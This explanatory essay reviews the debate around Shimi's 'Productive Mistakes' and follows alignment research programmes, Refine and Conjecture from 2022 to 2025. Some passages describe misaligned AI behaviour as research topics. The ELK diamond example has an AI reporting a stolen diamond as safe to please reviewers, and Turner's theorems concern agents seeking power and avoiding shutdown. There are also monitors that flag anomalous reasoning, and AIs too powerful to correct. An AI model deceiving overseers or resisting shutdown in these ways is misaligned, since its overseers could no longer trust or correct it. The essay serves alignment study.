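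Ngo then applied the test to alignment by listing eight candidate insights. One, which underlies much of Hubinger's work, was that an AI could be capable without having incentives for long-term misbehaviour. He thought none of the eight was powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He had also spent a long time wondering which part of Christiano's project on eliciting an AI's knowledge was meant to handle the difficult task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones. When he asked, Christiano's main answer was that the matching might be easy.

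Ngo demanded so much because he saw alignment as adversarial. In his view, the same optimization that produces general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment. He therefore thought that researchers who explore without a powerful insight to guide them are less likely to find a real exception to this pattern than a proposal "where you can no longer spot the flaw". Loosely directed exploration often produces measurable improvements in ordinary machine learning, but he expected it to produce appealing errors in alignment.

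Shimi liked having an explicit test drawn from the history of science, but thought Ngo's was too strong. He predicted that almost any great discovery, if traced back far enough, will have a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea. He offered this as an empirical claim and asked for counterexamples. He also accused Ngo of a double standard for judging Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories but Turing before he had proved anything substantial. Some discoveries also change what counts as a good answer. On one reading, Galileo redefined rest and movement to make them consistent with a moving Earth, which could have looked to his contemporaries like changing the rules.

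Ngo replied that he was "a fan of productive mistakes". He rejected the charge of a double standard because Darwin and Einstein had their big insights long before they had mature theories, decades before in Darwin's case. But he thought the disagreement might be mostly about communication. Some researchers claim an insight that could plausibly solve alignment, while others have little traction but are following the best lead they have. Ngo said he would be pretty happy if his post just got people to admit when they were in the second group, and Shimi agreed. Both thought clear labels would help newcomers. Ngo said he had spent a long time working out his objections to Hubinger's posts because he didn't know which insight they depended on.

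In the same thread, Shimi and another commenter largely agreed that the test is useful for judging a claimed breakthrough but may not be a good way to decide which research to pursue. Shimi's objection succeeds against the second use, because a test that only finished ideas can pass doesn't help much in choosing what to work on. But he did not answer the adversarial argument in that exchange. Planets don't become harder to predict as astronomers improve, so if Ngo was right that alignment is adversarial, Shimi's historical examples from astronomy and chemistry are less relevant to it.

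Eric Drexler, who models advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent, rejected the premise that Ngo and Shimi shared. He argued that alignment is engineering, because it aims to make something rather than understand something that already exists. Engineers achieved spaceflight, and went from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics, by improving and combining many components, so he thought it would be a mistake to ask which component solved the hard problem.

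Drexler's examples support Shimi's tolerance of partial work, perhaps more directly than Shimi's own, since an engineer can use a component that solves only a small part of a problem. But rocket engineers already had Newton's mechanics and could test an engine on the ground. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes modern AI engineering as building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, without trying to comprehend minds. Engineers who don't know how their components work have less reason to trust the combination. Ngo had allowed that alignment might turn out to be mostly engineering, so his view of how hard the problem is differs from that paper's.

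### Mistakes in the wrong place

In July 2022 John Wentworth advised newcomers to identify the hard parts of alignment and work on those. He warned that they would otherwise spend several years on ideas that left the field no better off. He thought the hard parts were mostly problems like understanding agency in general and finding out what goes on inside neural networks. He also thought researchers needed an intuitive story about where their work was going, or they would catalogue patterns and lose sight of the goal. He added that the story is useful "even if it turns out to be wrong".

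Wentworth therefore accepted productive mistakes, as long as they concerned the hard parts. This is a version of the test that the commenters under Shimi's essay had asked for. Shimi broadly agreed and raised several difficulties:

- The hard part might be impossible, in which case the advice should include trying to prove that.
- Researchers who accept any story at all get no guidance from it. Shimi thought there was an art, and hopefully a science, to finding stories that "bias towards productive mistakes".
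- Researchers can fall in love with a neat formal definition and stop seeing what it leaves out.

On the last point, Wentworth answered that when a concept has no right formal definition, the concept was usually confused to begin with. Another reader sided with Shimi and compared the danger to measuring what is easy to measure and then deciding that nothing else exists. Shimi's second difficulty seems more serious for his own position, because he and Wentworth both relied on good judgement about which wrong stories are worth following, and neither could say how a newcomer acquires it.

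Wentworth was much gloomier in his December 2024 post-mortem of the field. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that most of them had chosen problems where they could make visible progress, and that newcomers had copied them. He wanted to recruit people with the technical skill to attack the hard parts, roughly that of a physics postdoc. If his diagnosis is right, the field's mistakes don't correct one another as Shimi hoped, because projects with easy results attract the followers. But the diagnosis depends on Wentworth's view of which problems are hard, and researchers who disagree with that view would count the same papers as progress.

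Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had made a more specific criticism in July 2022. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point suddenly generalise, making it competent in many new areas at once, but that the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not generalise with them. He reviewed a series of alignment plans, including some by researchers Shimi had praised, and argued that most did not address this problem.

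Shimi had already conceded that none of the approaches was good enough, but Soares objected that most of them didn't even address the central difficulty. A partial answer to that difficulty gives later researchers something to correct, while a good answer to a side issue may not. How much this objection weakens the essay depends on whether AI abilities will outrun alignment as abruptly as Soares expects. Someone who expects gradual change has less reason to dismiss all the other work as irrelevant.

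### How many approaches are enough?

Roman Leventov thought Shimi wanted too many approaches to alignment. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, he asked the training programme for alignment researchers to teach more philosophy of science, and cited Shimi with approval on why alignment research is hard to do well. In the discussion under the letter, he quoted Shimi as saying that the field needs far more conceptual approaches than it has, a line that does not appear in "Productive Mistakes". Leventov disagreed, arguing that with limited resources and short timelines the best number was five to seven, or even fewer.

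He reasoned that each sound approach captures part of the complexity of human values, so a portfolio of more than three or four would capture almost all of it. The choice of approaches would therefore matter little, and the existing ones already had momentum. To use invented numbers, if each approach captured 60% of whatever the others had missed, four would capture about 97%. This works only if the approaches miss different things. If they all miss the same thing, as Soares feared, a fifth of the same kind won't help, but a strange new one might.

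An organiser of the programme was "a bit confused" by the reference to Shimi, whom the organiser read as arguing for more originality. Leventov explained that this was why he had quoted him. The organiser disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, seeing some chance that the field would need radically new methods. One worry was that developers who aligned their AI with existing methods might lose out to competitors who hadn't aligned theirs. Leventov thought there was about a 10% chance that this worry was valid.

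Shimi and Leventov are closer on the number of programmes than their argument suggests. Shimi's essay defends seven by name, which is within Leventov's range, though it adds "many other works". They disagree about what the next researcher should do. A 10% chance that the existing approaches leave a fatal gap seems enough to justify some people looking for new ones, even if most effort goes into the existing ones.

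### Mistakes that nobody gets to correct

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. A commenter on Shimi's essay noted that a failed start-up badly hurts only a few people, whereas alignment puts everyone's lives at stake. Wentworth developed a related argument later in 2022. People usually solve engineering problems by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for advanced AI, he argued, humanity will probably be fine, so alignment research matters most where it doesn't. It might fail because an AI becomes too powerful too quickly for anyone to fix it, or because its developers trained it to produce results that look good to them, which hides its flaws.

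Yudkowsky and Soares made the one-try problem central to their 2025 book. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods must work on the first AI capable of it. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair once it has left.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raises a similar worry about using weaker AIs to align stronger ones step by step. AI progress might be slow enough for that to work, but more likely nobody will know whether the alignment methods are good enough. Developers would then have to choose between gambling on deployment and holding back a system that they should in fact deploy.

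Shimi's essay defends errors in research ideas and does not discuss errors in deployed systems. A wrong theorem or flawed proposal doesn't kill anyone, and other researchers can find the flaw by argument, as Gödel did with Hilbert's plan. Someone who believes that the first superhuman AI has to work on the first try can still want researchers to make as many mistakes as possible on paper beforehand, since having only one attempt gives them more reason to find errors early.

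That answers much of the objection, but research mistakes can carry over into deployed systems. Some flaws may show up only in systems far more capable than those available for testing. Kepler could correct Copernicus because he had Tycho's observations, but nobody can observe a superhuman AI before someone builds one. If neither argument nor testing on weaker systems exposes an error, developers may build it into a superhuman AI.

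Research can also do harm without reaching a deployed system, by speeding up AI itself. The discussion of *What just happened*, a later retrospective on the alignment field, includes the charge that the community set out to advance alignment faster than AI's capabilities and did the reverse. The retrospective's author defended MIRI's old plan on the grounds that it "failed gracefully", because its first step was to develop theory rather than spend heavily on systems nobody understood. A commenter replied that a real theory of intelligence would also help people build more capable AI. The author accepted this as an important gap in the argument, but still thought that conceptual work favoured alignment more than other research did.

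Shimi could have added to his advice that mistakes should do little harm, which is the case when other people can find them before anyone relies on them and when publishing them doesn't help anyone build a dangerous system sooner. Much of the work he defends probably meets the first condition, because it consists of arguments and theorems that others can check. The second is harder to judge in advance, because research that reveals more about how intelligence works may also be more useful to people who are not working on alignment.

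## What became of the idea and of the research it defended

Six days after publishing the essay, Shimi announced Refine, a three-month incubator for new conceptual alignment researchers. Conjecture hosted it and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Shimi thought the mentoring available to newcomers steered them into a few existing research directions. He wanted people who would develop radically different agendas of their own, as Christiano and Kosoy had.

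### Refine

Participants spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the particular difficulties of learning about alignment. The syllabus included productive mistakes. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, got feedback and wrote the ideas up. Shimi was the main mentor. He reasoned that a generalist who saw value in almost any approach would impose fewer assumptions than a specialist. Five established researchers, including Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger and Wentworth, agreed to judge some of the results.

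The only cohort ran from August to October 2022. Its members were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored Refine 0 out of 5 on its stated aim. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Still, the group had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

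Shimi's explanation was that he had not pushed hard enough towards the target at any stage. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should also have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could cope with working independently, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. During the programme, the group had mostly discussed Shimi's own frameworks and given feedback on ideas. He now thought participants should have started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment. That might have made their agendas more alike, though it fits his requirement that people know the standard ways to fail before they try something strange.

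Refine's five participants are too few to show much about its method. If each had a 20% chance of leaving with a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, all five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The result is strong evidence only against much higher rates, such as 45%, at which all five would fail about 5% of the time. Shimi also scored the results within weeks of the program's end, and new agendas can take years to develop. Because he recruited from the usual communities, Refine barely tested his claim that people with unusual angles uncover more hidden evidence.

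At least one Refine participant, Gietelink Oldenziel, later worked on a fairly new line of research called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists him among the people in the field, though this doesn't show that Refine led him there.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers. He wrote that it meant leaving the hardest question, what concretely needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be right with more time, or for someone with no plan of their own, but he had a plan. He also thought that SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was doing a great job of producing conceptual researchers. He had given its organisers some of his material about productive mistakes, and the main thing he did not expect them to cover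 was recruiting people from very different backgrounds, which Refine hadn't managed either.

His own plan was the work of Conjecture's epistemology team, which he had described in September in *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022). The team interviewed alignment researchers, who often named four activities as difficult and demanding: running experiments, formalising intuitions, combining scattered insights and proving theorems. Shimi replied that scientists had managed without each of these at some point. Michael Faraday, for example, found the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. The team therefore wanted to find the research habits that people followed without noticing, and to offer alternatives from history. But Faraday made up for his lack of formal mathematics by being very good at experiments, another of the four activities, so his example doesn't show that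 alignment researchers can easily avoid the activity that is holding them up.

### Conjecture's retrospective

The day before Shimi's post-mortem, Conjecture published an equally severe review of its first eight months, written by Connor Leahy and three colleagues other than Shimi. They concluded that most of the company's efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had proposed that the basic units of a neural network might be polytopes rather than individual neurons. Polytopes are regions of the network's internal states within which it behaves linearly. The reviewers saw no clear way to use this idea. They also said that a popular post on language models as simulators had not helped experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions, and that the epistemology team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

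The reviewers were looking for results that made them think "woah, that really works". This standard conflicts with Shimi's essay, because a productive mistake would usually fail to meet it until somebody else had corrected the mistake. Shimi could accept all the review's findings and still think that the polytope work, for example, was worth having.

The change in how Conjecture published fits the essay much better. Leahy and his colleagues thought they had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They promised to publish "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff" and to invite criticism. They moved from long projects to much faster cycles, and reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in its first six.

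In the comments under Conjecture's review, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda strongly agreed with publishing short, unpolished experiments. He added that academics have a reason to withhold partial results, since their work can become much harder to publish if a rival publishes first. Another commenter, Alex Flint, thought that people who had made real progress on alignment had done so by concentrating on the problem for long periods, and asked how Conjecture chose what to do in a two-week sprint. Fast cycles probably suit interpretability better than conceptual work, because an experiment on a neural network can show within days that an idea is wrong.

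Conjecture also narrowed its research to a single unifying agenda. The reviewers still believed that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but said they didn't have the money for one. This doesn't contradict Shimi's argument, because a field can be varied even if each organisation specialises. But Refine had also closed, so Conjecture was no longer doing much to provide the variety he had asked for.

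### The programmes that kept their shape

The seven research programmes Shimi defended have had very different histories. Arb Research's review covers most of them up to late 2025. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so their staff estimates are rough.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism has changed little. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers hypotheses that each give exact odds for everything it might observe. Kosoy's agent can also use hypotheses that leave some odds open, each corresponding to a set of probability distributions. The agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Suppose a bet pays £10, and the agent knows only that its chance of winning is between 30% and 60%. The worst-case expected payment is £3, so the agent would prefer a certain £4.

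Shimi worried that this work did not address how to infer human values, and that it was too general for other people to pick up easily. He hoped it would help with agents that have to reason about a world containing themselves. In 2025 Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were working on Kosoy's wider agenda. Alexander Appel and Kosoy recently wrote a paper on how much such an agent can lose while it learns, and Brittany Gelb has written an explanation of why alignment might need the theory. The work continues, but the small number of researchers suggests that Shimi was right to worry that others would find it hard to pick up.

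Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Shimi was unsure whether it was true or would lead to a practical way of finding the concepts inside an AI. He hoped that even if it was false, work on it might suggest how to make an AI use concepts that people share.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell have since worked out conditions under which two agents' concepts must match. For example, a long series of flips of a bent coin can be split into two halves. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about one half from the other, and anyone can estimate the bias well from either half alone. If Alice has a concept whose value she can work out exactly from either half, and Bob has a concept that makes the halves independent once he knows its value, then Bob's concept must determine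 Alice's. Otherwise, even knowing the value of his own concept, Bob could still learn something about Alice's from the first half, and therefore about the second half, so the halves would not be independent. When both concepts have both properties, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob can translate between them.

This is progress on Shimi's first doubt, but it doesn't show that the concepts people care about most, such as fairness or harm, meet the conditions. Arb Research lists several critics of the programme alongside related work by others. One related idea, the "Platonic representation hypothesis", is that different neural networks increasingly represent the world in similar ways. That would support Wentworth's guess, but the similarity between the two ideas doesn't show that his work influenced the hypothesis.

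Byrnes studies how to align an AI that learns in roughly the way a human brain does. Shimi doubted that anyone would build one before ordinary machine learning produced AGI, but thought Byrnes had found a reliable way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still considered such an AI a danger and expected someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's main learning algorithm, which he thinks is more powerful than language models. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, so Shimi's doubt that brain-like AI will come first is better supported now than it was then.

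Byrnes's main project in *My AGI safety research* (2024) was to reverse-engineer human social instincts, and he believed he had made huge progress on how drives like compassion and norm-following might work in the brain. He then sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience and spent 2025 trying to apply what he knew directly to alignment. *My AGI safety research* compares this to wading through waist-deep mud. By the end of the year he had a long list of things he had learned and two plans that he called sketchy. His experience fits Shimi's claim that one angle yields less evidence over time. It also suggests that turning an interesting result into an alignment method, which Shimi's essay mostly leaves to later researchers, can be harder than getting the result.

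### The programmes that changed or lost their authors

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief might steal it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know the diamond is gone, but if training rewards whatever looks right to human reviewers, it also rewards the AI for saying the diamond is safe. Shimi disagreed with ARC's constraints, its statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but he valued ELK because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

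ARC has since moved to the more basic problem of explaining mathematically why a network behaves as it does. In the diamond example, the AI normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. With such an explanation, a monitor could raise an alarm if the AI made the same prediction for some other reason. According to Arb Research, ARC now wants explanations that predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on sample inputs would. Sampling is likely to miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens on one input in a billion has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples.

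ELK has the best-documented influence of the seven. ARC's current work grew out of it, and researchers elsewhere use it as a reference point. For example, Arb Research points out that a separate family of proposals, which aim for mathematical guarantees about an AI's outputs, doesn't require a solution to ELK. Nobody has solved the original problem, and David Matolcsi has written a critique of ARC's newer agenda that describes the obstacles it faces.

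Turner's theorems concern why agents with very different goals might all seek power. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off, and any of three others if it stays on. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in a random order, then three times out of four its favourite will be one that requires staying on. Turner proved more general results by taking a goal, swapping which outcomes it values, and counting how many of the resulting goals favour keeping options open. Shimi wondered whether this set of swapped goals reflected how real AI systems get their goals, and whether the theorems left out how agents spend power. He hoped the theorems would lead to ways of choosing goals that make power-seeking less likely.

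Turner soon found a more basic problem with the theorems, which are about agents that choose the best actions for a given reward or were trained by a good enough learning process. In July 2022, three months after Shimi's essay, he concluded that a system trained with rewards will not necessarily try to get them, because a reward often only determines how strongly each example changes the system. He wrote that this realisation made him start to doubt his view of alignment, and he has since listed the thousands of hours he spent on the theorems among his mistakes.

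Turner now works at Google DeepMind, where his recent papers are about training and steering language models. Other researchers still use formal models to predict properties of future AI, such as power-seeking. Turner's case could be an example of a productive mistake in Shimi's sense, since recognising the error changed how he thought. It is plausible, but not documented, that the theorems themselves led to his later methods.

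Hubinger's training stories are a format for arguing that a training process is safe. A developer describes what kind of system the training should produce and explains why it would produce that system and not another that behaves the same way during training. Shimi was unsure that this was the right way to argue for guarantees and thought it might have blind spots, but he hoped it would give researchers a common language for describing how prosaic methods fail.

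Hubinger is now at Anthropic, where Arb Research lists him with the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. That work clearly still addresses his questions, but there is less evidence that researchers still use his format, the training story. Some now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. These resemble training stories, but engineers in other industries used safety cases long before Hubinger's proposal, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

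Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" (RAAPs) to explain harm that no single AI system causes. For example, companies might keep automating their work to avoid losing to competitors, until the economy no longer serves people. Replacing any one company or AI would change little, because another would take its place. Shimi questioned whether competition was strong enough to cause this, and whether anyone could separate the effects of the process from those of the agents in it. He appreciated the attempt to bring this kind of thinking into a field that had neglected it.

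That gap is now smaller. Arb Research has one entry for theories of aligning multiple AIs and another for tools. It lists Critch under both and estimates that each has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time researchers. Critch's account also closely resembles the worry, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, that people will lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. Critch is still involved, but many of the other researchers come from game theory and may have reached the subject without him.

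Shimi's forecast that many of the seven would shift, change direction or end was therefore broadly right, though fairly safe, since few research programmes stay the same for three and a half years. ARC changed its problem, Turner moved on from his theorems, Hubinger and Critch work on broader versions of their questions, and Byrnes switched from neuroscience to applying it. ELK is the clearest case of work that left pieces other people needed, which is a harder test. The field has mostly grown elsewhere. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs, compared with at most about 10 on each of the programmes of Kosoy, Wentworth, Byrnes and ARC.

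### Shimi's later work

By 2024 Shimi was calling for a different response to short timelines. In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour, Shimi and two co-authors argue that humanity must oppose the race to build AGI and set up global governance that can control the technology. They think that living safely with AI far more capable than people would take Nobel-worthy breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding. They suspect there isn't enough time for this, and say that current technical safety work is not on track.

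In the 2022 essay, Shimi treated the tight deadline as a reason to speed up alignment research. Leahy and colleagues want to stop the race that creates the deadline. The two views are consistent, because a field that advances by correcting mistakes benefits from more time to correct them. But the emphasis has shifted far from the essay's encouragement to try strange new approaches.

Shimi still used the essay's central idea in March 2025, in a post about the historian Ada Palmer's book on how later generations invented the Renaissance. He praised Palmer for offering a simple new model after taking apart the old ones. He argued that even if the model is wrong in places, later scholars can examine it and turn "the likely productive mistake into better histories". The post links to the 2022 essay but is about how people learn from history, and it doesn't revisit whether alignment researchers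 can make and correct enough mistakes in time.

His interests have also broadened. He renamed his newsletter "For Methods", a reply to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method*, and announced that he wanted to study the techniques people use to do difficult things in every field, from crafts to sport. He had reviewed Feyerabend's book years earlier in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, a series he wrote to build better tools for alignment research. The newsletter's first large subject was how biologists and linguists reconstruct family trees of species and languages. He still rejects the idea of one true scientific method, a position close to the essay's case for variety, but he now applies the argument to human skill in general.
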